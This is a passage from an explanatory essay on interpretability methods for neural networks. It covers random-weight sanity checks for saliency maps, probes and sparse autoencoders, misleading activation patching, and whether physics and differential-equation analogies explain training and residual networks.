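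This is a serious criticism of Guided BackProp and of judging maps by eye, but it doesn't apply to all saliency methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 follow-up, compared eight methods and found that all those that don't modify the gradient calculation produce different maps when the weights are randomised. Adebayo and colleagues add that a map that ignores the weights may still reflect the network's architecture. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a method that used the weights to generate random noise would also pass.

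### Control tasks for probes

Probes raise a similar problem, because a probe is itself a trained model and may learn the task without much help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 labels, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe could succeed on this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

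| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy by only 0.1 points but made the probe much better at memorising. On the harder task of finding which word another word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version than on the real one.

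Control tasks can also change conclusions about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore come from making individual words easier to recognise, rather than from representing grammar better.

The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests there suggested the opposite. The paper disputes the assumption, on which selectivity relies, that random labels cannot correspond to anything in the network's activations. Each label depends on a word, and the activations contain information about which word it is, so a high score on the control task may reflect the network as well as the probe.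 This makes selectivity more useful for comparing probes than for proving that a network represents grammar.

Researchers still use control tasks, and can design them to rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by identifying a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. Performance is measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, which is too large a difference for position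 alone to explain.

### Autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model then described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, and used the descriptions to predict which words would activate each feature. For the largest model, the predictions were about as good for the random copies as for the trained original.

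The features of the random networks mostly correspond to individual words. In one untrained network, a feature responded to the word "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or Asics shoes. Such a feature gets a high score because it is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word different random numbers, so that no word had a stable representation, the scores fell almost to chance.

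They also found a measure that does distinguish the networks. If pt is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on word t, its entropy is

H = −Σ pt log2 pt.

A feature that responds to only one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to two words has an entropy of 1. In the trained networks, entropy increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different words but still had accurate descriptions. Features of the random networks did not become more complex in later layers. Given this difference, Heap and colleagues argue that an average score for descriptions cannot show what the autoencoders have found, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

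Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead left the language model unchanged and made the autoencoder partly random. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. This version scored 0.88 for the quality of its features' descriptions, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. It was also at least as good for editing facts, a test in which researchers try, for example, to make a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

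This is less damaging than it sounds, because a direction can still learn a lot by moving 37 degrees. If it starts at right angles to a real feature, it can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature, where 1 is a perfect match. When Korznikov and colleagues kept the random directions fixed, the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the normal autoencoder. Learning the directions therefore helps, but random ones score high enough that a successful edit is weak evidence of a real feature.

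Which features are recovered also depends on the type of autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while a variant called BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common features, although all four reconstructed the activations about equally well.

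### Interventions that create their own effect

Researchers often respond to doubts about correlations by intervening on the network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that interventions can mislead as well. They studied patching along a direction, which changes a particular combination of activations and leaves the rest alone. If v is a direction of length 1, and pA and pB measure how far the activations of runs A and B extend along it, then patching from A into B gives

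activations of B + (pA − pB) v.

Patching can give a misleading result in the three-unit network. At x = 5 the activations (a, b, c) are (5, 5, 0), and at x = 1 they are (1, 1, 0). Let v be (0, 1, 1)/√2, which combines b and c. Patching the component along v from the first run into the second gives (1, 3, 2), and the output is 1 + 2 · 2 = 5. This is the right output for x = 5, as if the direction stored x, but the network never uses b, and c is 0 in both runs. The component along v differs between the runs because of b and affects the output because of c, so the patch activates a path that is inactive in normal use.

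Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in a language model that had to complete sentences containing two names. They used a popular method to search for directions that change the model's answer when patched, and found one that seemed to store the position of the names. But this direction was in a layer that, according to an earlier analysis, contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions are probably common.

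It is debatable whether this is an illusion, because a useful part of a network can fit the same description. In the absolute-difference network, the difference h1 − h2 distinguishes the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) but doesn't affect the output, while the sum h1 + h2 affects the output but is the same for both inputs. Combining the two directions equally gives h1, which the network uses. The sum seems dormant only because of the choice of inputs, since it changes between (3, 1) and (5, 1). Researchers therefore need to check a direction on a wide range of inputs before calling it dormant.

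Makelov and colleagues also discuss another description of their result, in which the layer contains two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel each other out. They consider this implausible because nearly every such layer between two communicating parts would then have to contain a cancelling pair. They don't reject patching altogether, and they use further experiments to confirm that a different direction does store the position of the names.

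### Several perfect explanations

More than one explanation may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit. They found many that computed XOR perfectly, and each circuit's units could be interpreted in several ways. They also tested two algorithms for XOR by changing a step in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then comparing the outputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in more than one part of the network.

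The absolute-difference network has a similar ambiguity. If its inputs can only be 0 or 1, it computes XOR. One can describe its last step as "h1 or h2 is active" or as "exactly one of h1 and h2 is active". These descriptions disagree only when both units are active, which never happens in normal use. Setting both units to 1 doesn't show which is correct, because the output is then 2, which is neither true nor false.

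Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network could use either description. Different explanations can also coexist because they answer different questions, but Méloux and colleagues kept the question the same. Their results are therefore a problem for anyone who claims to have found the algorithm that a network uses. It is less clear how far this problem extends to larger networks. A task with more possible inputs than XOR's four would rule out more explanations, but a larger network also contains many more possible circuits.

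### Checking a reported finding

For any reported finding, readers should ask what the method produces when there is nothing to find. Answering that takes a control that removes what the researchers claim to have found and keeps as much else as possible. If Heap and colleagues had compared trained networks only with the control in which words had no stable representation, the autoencoders would have passed the test easily.

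Another test is whether the finding predicts the result of an intervention, preferably on inputs the researchers did not use to find it. Inserting an activation and removing it test different claims, so a strong case includes both. The researchers should also show whether the altered activations resemble those in normal use, and whether the intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact.

The remaining check is to look for another explanation of the same results. For example, a model that repeated the place James had in mind would score 1.00 on his beliefs and badly on the facts. Removing the three heads in Wang and colleagues' experiment may therefore have left Pythia copying from the prompt without understanding whose belief it was. A prompt that gives James and Maria different mistaken beliefs and then asks about one of them could help decide between these explanations.

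A method's class in a taxonomy is a poor predictor of whether the method will pass such checks. The gradient and Guided BackProp are both saliency methods, but only the gradient's map changes when the network's weights are randomized. Probes differ greatly in selectivity, and autoencoders differ in how many known features they recover. Fan and colleagues mention the problem with saliency maps, but none of their five criteria for a good interpretation method requires a random control. An edge detector would do well on two of the criteria, completeness and universality, because it works on any image and for any network. Knowing the class helps a reader choose the right control, such as random weights for a saliency map or random labels for a probe.

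## When a mathematical analogy counts as an explanation

Shuffled labels and random weights can show whether a probe has found anything, but they cannot test the claim that the noise in training is a temperature, because that claim compares two sets of equations. Much of what Fan and colleagues count as mathematical and physical interpretation similarly compares a network with something scientists already understand, such as a magnet. To judge whether such a comparison explains the network, we first have to know what it means.

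### What an analogy claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogy as a comparison between two systems, the source and the target. It uses terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. People who argue from an analogy use the known similarities to support a guess about one of these neutral features.

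The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished horizontal relations, which link an item in the source of an analogy with its counterpart in the target, from vertical relations, which link items within one system, such as a cause and its effect. Joseph Priestley's 1769 argument about electricity has both kinds.

| | Gravity (source) | Static electricity (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Hollow sphere of uniform density | Hollow sphere with uniform charge |
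| Observation | No force inside | No force inside |
| Law | Force falls with the square of distance | Priestley's guess: the same |

Each row shows a horizontal relation. The vertical relation is that the law and the arrangement together entail the observation. Physicists knew that this entailment held for gravity, and the same mathematics works for electricity, so Priestley had a good reason to propose the law in the bottom right corner.

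*Justifying the use of purely formal analogies in physics* (Fraser 2022) examines the philosopher Paul Bartha's account of analogical arguments. Bartha requires a known vertical relation, meaning a relation among the source system's own features, and a chance that the same pattern holds in both systems. In the empirical sciences, he also requires some of the similarities to be physical. Priestley's argument meets this last condition because gravity and electricity are both forces.

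Fraser rejects the last requirement because of a case from the 1970s, when Kenneth Wilson and John Kogut took a method from the theory of magnets and used it in particle physics. The equations of the two theories corresponded, but the physical features they described did not. Space in the magnet corresponded to space and time together in the particle theory, and causes in one did not correspond to causes in the other. The transfer still succeeded because Wilson and Kogut wanted a way to construct a model, which only required the mathematics to match.

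But Fraser also holds that we can't infer physical facts about the target from a purely formal analogy, and urges caution in basing explanations on one. Physicists do use the borrowed method to explain how magnets behave near the temperature at which they become magnetic, but that explanation depends on what the equations mean for magnets, not on the resemblance to particles. By the same reasoning, a researcher may use a calculation from the theory of magnets to study a network, but the calculation explains the network only if its quantities correspond to something in the network and its equations hold there.

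### Exact mappings, limits and fitted regularities

Writers often call a theory an analogy when it makes a stronger claim than that. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and the loss is w²/2. The gradient is w, so each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − η. If the steps become infinitely small, gradient descent turns into gradient flow:

dw/dt = −w.

A ball moving through thick syrup in a bowl of the same shape obeys this equation too, with its position in place of w. The mapping is exact, so anything one can prove about the ball's position from the equation is also true of the weight.

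Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size η goes to zero. If w starts at 1, ten steps with η = 0.1 reduce it to 0.35, and gradient flow reduces it to 0.37 in the same time. With η = 2.5, however, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so w grows without bound, although gradient flow would still bring it to zero. Gradient flow is therefore a good guide to gradient descent only when the steps are small. In this case we can calculate the boundary, since gradient descent diverges when the curvature of the loss, here 1, exceeds 2/η.

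A fitted regularity is a formula that matches measurements but that no one has derived. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) discusses neural scaling laws, in which the loss on new data falls as a power of the amount of training data, the network's size or the amount of computation. If the exponent for data were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the loss by about 21%. Developers can use such a formula to plan, but no theory yet reliably predicts the exponent, so the formula doesn't explain why the loss falls at that rate.

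Researchers can sometimes derive part of a regularity that they first found by fitting data. For example, when every training step uses all the data, the largest curvature of the loss typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. The calculation above explains why 2/η matters. Damian and colleagues showed that the oscillations keep training from diverging at that point by pushing the weights towards regions where the loss curves less. Researchers still don't know why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

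Someone who draws an ordinary analogy claims less than any of these. For example, the ball in syrup has a temperature, but the equation it shares with training doesn't establish whether training has one.

### The case for theory

Fan and colleagues have good reason to call mathematical theory essential, because one of the three levels of transparency they adopt from Lipton is an understanding of training. A proof of why gradient descent finds good weights would provide that understanding, which no saliency map could provide.

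Their survey also shows how much the theorists had to assume. One proof that training can find the best weights assumes a single hidden layer, units that square their inputs, and normally distributed data. In a study by Ye and colleagues, each pair of ReLU units combines into a linear unit, much as h1 − h2 equals x1 − x2 in the small network. A network simplified this way could not compute the absolute difference.

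Simon and colleagues are more ambitious. They expect a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how training changes a network's weights, internal representations and performance, and they offer five lines of evidence that it is emerging.

Some simplified networks are already solvable. One kind has no nonlinearities, but its training is still complicated, because the weights multiply each other. Take two weights in a row, so that y = abx, and let σ be the correct value of the product ab. If a and b start out equal, and with a suitably scaled loss, the product s = ab follows

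ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

under gradient flow. When s is small it grows slowly, then it speeds up and levels off at σ. Starting from 0.01, it gets halfway to σ at time 2.3 if σ is 1, but at time 0.75 if σ is 4. Saxe and colleagues found in 2014 that whole networks of this kind, with suitable data and starting weights, split into independent parts that learn in this way, the strongest first. Networks with nonlinearities also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

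Another line of evidence comes from limits. Physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles and apply it to gas in real containers, and theorists similarly study networks of infinite width or depth. The third is simple empirical laws, such as the scaling laws and the rise of the curvature to 2/η.

Simon and colleagues also point to progress with hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. One theory describes how the learning rate and the starting weights should change with a network's width, so developers can find a good learning rate on a narrow network and use it on a wide one. The theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and it does not fully explain why this works so well at ordinary widths.

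The last line of evidence is that different networks often behave alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. There is also evidence that networks trained on different tasks develop similar internal representations, but the measured similarity depends heavily on how researchers compare them.

Simon and colleagues list seven qualities they want from the theory. It should be fundamental (derived from the basic equations of training), mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble (explicit about where it fails). A comprehensive theory should cover training, representations and final weights in one picture, but leave out detail that doesn't help anyone understand them.

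They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They admit that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, such as what a feature represents. But it could show when common assumptions in mechanistic research hold, for example that features correspond to directions in activation space, or that a circuit occupies a few identifiable components. Such results would help researchers who have found easily described features even in networks with random weights.

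### Networks in general and one trained network

A theorem about all networks may explain very little about any one of them. In physics, Noether's theorem connects symmetries with conserved quantities; energy is conserved, for instance, because the laws of physics are the same at all times. Simon and colleagues describe a counterpart in networks. One can double the weights into a ReLU unit and halve the weight out of it without changing the output. For a unit with incoming weights w1 and w2, outgoing weight v and no bias, it follows that gradient flow keeps

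w1² + w2² − v²

constant. If h1 has incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weight 0.5, the quantity is 1.75. One step of gradient descent on the example (3, 1), with η = 0.1, changes the weights to 1.3, −0.9 and 0.9, and the quantity to 1.69. With η = 0.01 it is 1.7494 after one step, so the law becomes more accurate as the steps get smaller.

The law explains something about training and is far more than a resemblance to physics. But it would hold just as well if the network were learning to add its inputs or to recognise animals, so nobody could learn from it that h1 measures how far x1 exceeds x2.

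### The case against

Sceptics can object that many theories only redescribe networks. Someone who renames the loss "energy" learns nothing about the network by doing so. The history of physics gives this objection some support. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought that atoms produced light of particular frequencies much as tuning forks produce notes, and they searched the frequencies for the corresponding patterns. Quantum theory later explained the frequencies in an entirely different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns of a worse outcome, in which a misleading analogy becomes entrenched because researchers collect data that fit it.

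Another objection is that the theories explain only idealised networks. Simon and colleagues themselves provide some of the best evidence for this. In one of their two main solvable models, training changes the weights so little that the network's output depends linearly on those changes. The network's internal representations hardly change, so it often needs more data than real networks do. They also have solvable models of richer learning, but each covers only part of the problem, and nobody has unified them. Theories of generalisation have had similar trouble. Fan and colleagues describe proven upper limits on a network's errors that become looser with more training data, when one would expect them to become tighter.

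Simon and colleagues answer five objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that large networks are recent, experiments on them require few resources, and other sciences also took decades. These are good reasons to keep trying, but not much evidence that the effort will succeed. Simon and colleagues also concede that explaining large language models from first principles will take a long time, but note that partial theories already help developers choose settings and trace outputs to training data. This shows that theory is useful, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how a language model reached a particular answer.

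Simon and colleagues tell those who care only about a model's high-level behaviour that researchers need to study networks at several levels, with mechanistic research connecting the mathematics of training to something like a psychology of models. To those who say the field needs a theory of data instead, they reply that it needs both. The small network is an example. It is trained only on examples where x1 is larger, so it never learns the right output weight for h2, and no theory of gradient descent could predict this without information about the examples. Finally, they tell those who expect AI systems to work out the theory first that people will still need a theory they can understand to oversee those systems.

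These replies give reasonable grounds for funding the research, but they don't show whether a particular analogy explains anything, which has to be checked for each analogy.

### Five tests

Five questions separate a useful explanation from a change of vocabulary:

1. Does every term the argument uses have a counterpart in the network?
2. Do the assumptions hold in real networks?
3. Does the analogy predict something that researchers did not already know?
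4. When someone changes the network or its training, does the result match the prediction?
5. Do researchers know where the analogy fails?

The claim that training noise is a temperature shows how the tests work. The noise arises because developers usually calculate each gradient on a small random batch of examples. In the earlier model, which fits one parameter, m, to the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the average gradient is zero at the best value, 3, but the gradients for the individual examples are 4, 2 and −6. If the developer uses one example at a time, m keeps moving around 3, as heat keeps a tiny particle moving around the bottom of a bowl.

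Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe this with the equation

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/S) · C(θ)^½ dW,

where θ stands for the parameters, L is the loss, S is the batch size, C measures how much the gradient varies between examples and dW is a random push. The factor η/S comes from a short calculation. Averaging over a batch reduces the variance of the gradient to C/S, and each step multiplies the random error by η. If time advances by η at every step, a period t contains t/η steps, so the total variance is (t/η) · η² · C/S = t · (η/S) · C. The effective temperature is therefore proportional to η/S.

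Huang and Deng include this correspondence in a longer dictionary of terms from the two fields. The table compares the terms relevant here, along with equilibrium.

| Physics | Training | Do they correspond? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Loss | Yes, the slope of each determines the downhill movement |
| Positions of particles | Parameters | Yes |
| Temperature | η/S | Only if the noise is equally strong everywhere and in every direction |
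| Equilibrium, with no net flow | Late training | Often not, because the parameters can keep circulating |

The doubtful rows assume that a single temperature can describe the noise. This works well in the model of 1, 2 and 6, where the noise has the same strength for every m. It doesn't work for the model y = wx with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). At w = 2 the model fits both examples perfectly, so both gradients are zero and there is no noise, whatever η/S is. At other values of w there is noise. Large networks can often fit all their training data too, and Huang and Deng report that the noise in these networks tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. In the physical analogy, the bowl would have to be hot in some places and directions and cold in others. The standard formula for how often a particle at a given temperature visits each position would then no longer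 apply.

The analogy does better on prediction. If only η/S matters, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size should leave training nearly unchanged, provided the developer halves the number of steps. Simon and colleagues report that this often works. Changing the two settings is an intervention on training, so the result counts as evidence under the fourth test. It is weaker evidence under the third, because Simon and colleagues describe this as a rule of thumb that the theory clarified. A better candidate for a new prediction comes from Malladi and colleagues, who extended the theory to optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight. They argued that the learning rate for these optimisers should grow with the square root of the batch size.

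A second prediction, about escape times, also fails. Heat can carry a particle over a barrier, and the average time this takes grows exponentially as the temperature falls. If the barrier is five times the temperature, halving the temperature makes the average escape time about 148 times as long. According to Huang and Deng, Mori and colleagues calculated that for networks trained on squared error, the escape time depends on a power of the learning rate. With a power of 3, for example, halving the learning rate would make the escape time only eight times as long.

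People also use the analogy to explain generalisation, arguing that noise drives training out of narrow valleys in the loss and into wide, flat ones, where networks do better on new data. But flatness is hard to define. Doubling the weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it cannot make the small network generalise worse, yet at (3, 1) the curvature of the squared error with respect to the outgoing weight rises from 8 to 32. Huang and Deng prefer to measure how many good solutions lie nearby, and they mention a model in which certain kinds of noise favour sharper regions.

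Researchers know a good deal about where the temperature itself fails. For the model of 1, 2 and 6, one can calculate exactly how widely m varies around 3 after long training, if the developer draws every example at random from all three:

variance of m = η/(1 − η) · (14/3)/S.

With η = 0.01 and S = 1 the variance is 0.0471, and doubling both settings gives 0.0476, so the rule holds closely. With η = 0.4 and S = 1 the variance is 3.1, and doubling both gives 9.3, so the rule fails. Huang and Deng restrict the formula to small learning rates and warn that it fails for large batches. The formula also needs a correction for momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next. If 90% carries over, the effective temperature is ten times as high, so a developer who switches momentum on and keeps η/S the same should not expect the same training run.

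## Residual networks as differential equations

The comparison of training noise with temperature concerns how a network's weights change. A different analogy takes the weights as given and compares the layers an input passes through with moments in time. It applies to residual networks, which He and colleagues introduced for recognising images. Where an ordinary layer replaces the numbers it receives, a residual block calculates a correction and adds it to them:

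u(n+1) = u(n) + f(u(n)).

Here u(n) is the list of activations that enters block n, and f is a small network whose weights usually differ between blocks. The path that carries u(n) forward unchanged is called a skip connection. Skip connections make networks of a thousand layers trainable, and transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also use them.

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Finite Layer Neural Networks*, credit Weinan E with noticing that this formula has the form of Euler's method for solving differential equations. Suppose a quantity changes at the rate du/dt = f(u). To estimate its value a short time Δt later, Euler's method assumes that the rate stays the same in the meantime:

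u(t + Δt) ≈ u(t) + Δt · f(u(t)).

With Δt = 1, this is a residual block. Fan and colleagues present this result first in their class of mathematical and physical analysis, and write that many residual networks "can be explained" as approximate solutions of differential equations.

A network with a single activation and N blocks, each with f(u) = −u/N, corresponds to the equation du/dt = −u. In one unit of time, the equation takes 1 to 1/e, or about 0.368. Ten blocks take 1 to 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, and a hundred take it to 0.366. Using ten times as many blocks makes the error about ten times smaller, so the equation describes a deep network of this kind very well.

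With f(u) = −1.5u, however, a block multiplies its input by −0.5. This sends 1 to −0.5 and −1 to 0.5, reversing their order. In a one-dimensional differential equation, two solutions would have to meet to change order. But solutions that meet stay equal from then on, provided the rate of change doesn't vary infinitely sharply with the value, so no such equation can reproduce this block. A second activation would remove the obstacle, because a half-turn in the plane swaps 1 and −1 without the two ever meeting.

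In *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) trained a 300-layer network to compute −x²/2, and the paths of different inputs crossed.

### Designs that came from the analogy

Lu and colleagues matched several existing networks with other methods for solving differential equations. For example, a block of PolyNet computes u + F(u) + F(F(u)). They interpret this as the first terms of an infinite series for the backward Euler method, which uses the rate of change at the end of each step instead of the beginning. They argue that PolyNet needs fewer blocks because backward Euler allows larger steps.

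This explanation is doubtful, because cutting the series short can remove the advantage. If F(u) = −1.5u, the exact equation takes 1 to 0.22 and backward Euler takes it to 0.4, but the PolyNet formula gives 1 − 1.5 + 2.25 = 1.75. Repeating the PolyNet step would make the number grow without bound, while even the ordinary residual block would shrink it.

Their own design is better evidence that the analogy is useful. They borrowed a method that uses the two previous values instead of one:

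u(n+1) = (1 − k)u(n) + k·u(n−1) + f(u(n)),

where training sets k separately for each block. With k = −0.1, each block repeats a tenth of the previous block's change before adding its own. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a 56-layer network of this type had an error rate of 6.31%. An ordinary residual network with 110 layers and twice as many parameters had 6.37%. On the harder CIFAR-100, the change reduced the error of a 164-layer network from 24.33% to 22.90%. These results support the design, but the extra connection might help for reasons unrelated to differential equations.

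Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, went further and removed the list of blocks. In a neural ODE, a network calculates the rate du/dt, and standard software solves the equation to get the output. The software sets the step sizes automatically, so it can do more work for a difficult input. Users can also trade precision for speed.

Neural ODEs also need much less memory to train. Gradient descent normally requires storing the activations of every layer, which take up far more space than the weights. Sander and colleagues describe a 152-layer residual network that needs about 22 GiB to calculate gradients for 128 photographs, although its parameters fit into 220 MiB. A neural ODE can instead recover earlier activations by solving the equation backwards from the output.

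One can try to run a residual network backward in the same way, by subtracting each correction instead of adding it. The block's input is unknown, so the correction has to be calculated from the block's output, which introduces an error. In the example with f(u) = −u/N, going back through ten blocks returns 0.904 instead of 1, and going back through a hundred returns 0.990. For the block that takes 1 to −0.5, the method returns −1.25 instead of 1.

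In a neural ODE, a differential equation defines the model, so there is no analogy to test. Researchers have used neural ODEs to model physical systems and generate images, and *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Modeling Socio-Economic Dynamics* (2026) applies them to data such as the proportion of households with concrete structures. Neural ODEs have done less well at image classification, the task residual networks were invented for. In 2022, Sander and colleagues knew of no neural ODE that did better than an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet.

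### Checking ordinary residual networks

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) still presents a network of infinite depth as converging "formally" to a neural ODE. The qualifier is needed because the network converges only if each block's correction shrinks in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of blocks, and the weights change smoothly from one block to the next.

Sander and colleagues show that a residual network can differ from the corresponding differential equation even when each block makes only a small correction. Suppose that each of L blocks adds θ²/L to its input, and that θ alternates between 1 and −1. Each block then adds 1/L, so the whole network adds 1. The differential equation also requires values of θ between the blocks. If these are interpolated linearly, θ repeatedly passes through zero and θ² averages only 1/3, so the equation adds 1/3, however deep the network is.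 Interpolating the corrections instead of the weights would remove the gap in this case, but the choice of what to interpolate matters unless neighbouring blocks are similar.

Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) tested whether trained networks meet the two assumptions. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, they trained networks of many depths, the deepest with 10,321 layers, and measured how the weights changed with depth. They found three patterns, none of which matched the assumptions.

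| Network | Trained weights | Limit at infinite depth |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh (a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity) | Shrink with depth and vary smoothly between layers | A differential equation, but a linear one |
| Fully connected, ReLU | A smooth trend plus irregular jumps between layers | Probably a stochastic differential equation |
| Convolutional, as used for images | A few stay large at any depth | Neither |

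The tanh networks had corrections of the form δ · tanh(Ah + b), where h is the list of activations. On artificial data, δ shrank roughly as L^−0.7 and the weights A as L^−0.3. At L = 10,000 layers, these factors are about 0.0016 and 0.063, and their product is 1/10,000, so the corrections shrink as the theory requires. But the numbers inside tanh shrink too, and tanh(z) is almost equal to z for small z, so the nonlinearity disappears in the limit.

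In the ReLU networks, the jumps in the weights resembled the steps of a random walk, which is why the limit includes a random term. When Cohen and colleagues removed the jumps and kept only the smooth trend, the training loss rose about tenfold. So part of what the network had learned depended on the jumps, which a smooth equation leaves out.

Training usually starts in a way that favours such irregularity, because developers normally give each block its own random weights. In *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022) studied networks at this stage, before training. Independent random corrections partly cancel, so 10,000 corrections of size 1 typically add up to about 100. Dividing each by 10,000 leaves a total of about 0.01, and the network hardly changes its input. Keeping the total near 1 requires dividing by the square root of the depth, here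 100, which leads to a stochastic differential equation. An ordinary differential equation requires the starting weights of neighbouring blocks to be related.

If neighbouring blocks start with similar weights, training may preserve the similarity. The blocks receive almost the same activations, so their gradients are almost the same and gradient descent changes their weights in almost the same way. Sander and colleagues proved this for networks without nonlinearities, if the initial loss is small. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to nonlinear networks with corrections divided by L, a smooth nonlinearity and starting weights that vary smoothly from block to block. The proof assumes training by gradient flow. It covers training for a limited time, or for unlimited time if the width also grows in proportion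 to the number of examples.

They then trained networks on CIFAR-10, starting either with the same random weights in every block or with independent random weights in each block. They judged by eye whether the trained weights varied smoothly.

| Nonlinearity | Starting weights | Accuracy on new images (%) | Smooth after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Same in every block | 79.9 | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 85.7 | No |
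| ReLU | Same in every block | 88.1 | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 88.4 | No |

Only the first network behaves like a differential equation, and it is the least accurate of the four. The division by L probably doesn't cause the lower accuracy, since all four networks use it. Sander and colleagues also found that adding this division to a standard 101-layer network left its accuracy at 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and about 78% on ImageNet.

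### Transformers as interacting particles

A transformer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers, and each layer adds a correction to every list. The correction for one word depends on the others, because attention mixes information between them. One can therefore picture the words as particles that move at each layer and influence each other's movement. Marion and colleagues cite several works that take this view, including a 2023 study by Geshkovski and colleagues of how clusters emerge.

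A simple model shows how clusters can form. Suppose each particle moves towards the average position of all the particles, at a rate equal to its distance from that average. Two particles starting at 0 and 4 both approach 2, and after one unit of time the distance between them is 4/e, or about 1.5. If this went on for long enough, the words they represent would become indistinguishable. Real transformers have different weights in each layer, a limited number of layers, and other components that process each word separately, so the simple model is a reason to look for clustering in a language model but doesn't establish that it happens.

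The choice of depth limit matters for transformers too. Simon and colleagues describe one limit that divides each layer's correction by the depth, so activations change smoothly, and another that divides it by the square root of the depth, so activations follow a stochastic differential equation. They cite 2025 work by Dey and colleagues in which transformers scaled in these two ways arrived at qualitatively different solutions. As of 2026, they consider it unclear which limit is more important to study. A researcher who calls a transformer a differential equation therefore has to specify which kind, which depends partly on how its developers scaled the layers.

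### What the equation explains

In the analogy, the network's blocks correspond to steps and its activations to positions. Only the state between two blocks has no counterpart in the network. The analogy's assumptions are a greater problem, because none of the trained networks that Cohen and colleagues examined satisfied them, and networks that do satisfy them have to be specially prepared.

The differential equation analogy has a mixed record on predictions. Lu and colleagues use the equation to explain why deleting a residual block after training does little harm, because the deletion only changes the size of a step. In the example with f(u) = −u/N, deleting one of ten blocks changes the result from 0.349 to 0.387, and deleting one of a hundred changes it from 0.366 to 0.370. But Veit and colleagues had already observed the effect and explained it by comparing a residual network to a collection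 of shallower networks. Any network whose blocks each make a small correction would behave similarly, whether or not its weights vary smoothly.

Experiments with backward calculation have a similar limitation. Sander and colleagues could not train a standard 101-layer network on ImageNet when they used the method in a group of 23 blocks. The method did work in a much deeper network, with 100 blocks in each group, which they had first trained with shared weights. That network's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.1%, still below the standard network's. However, their analysis shows that recovering the activations requires only small corrections, not smoothly varying weights. The result is therefore evidence that the method can work at great depth, but not that the network follows a differential equation.

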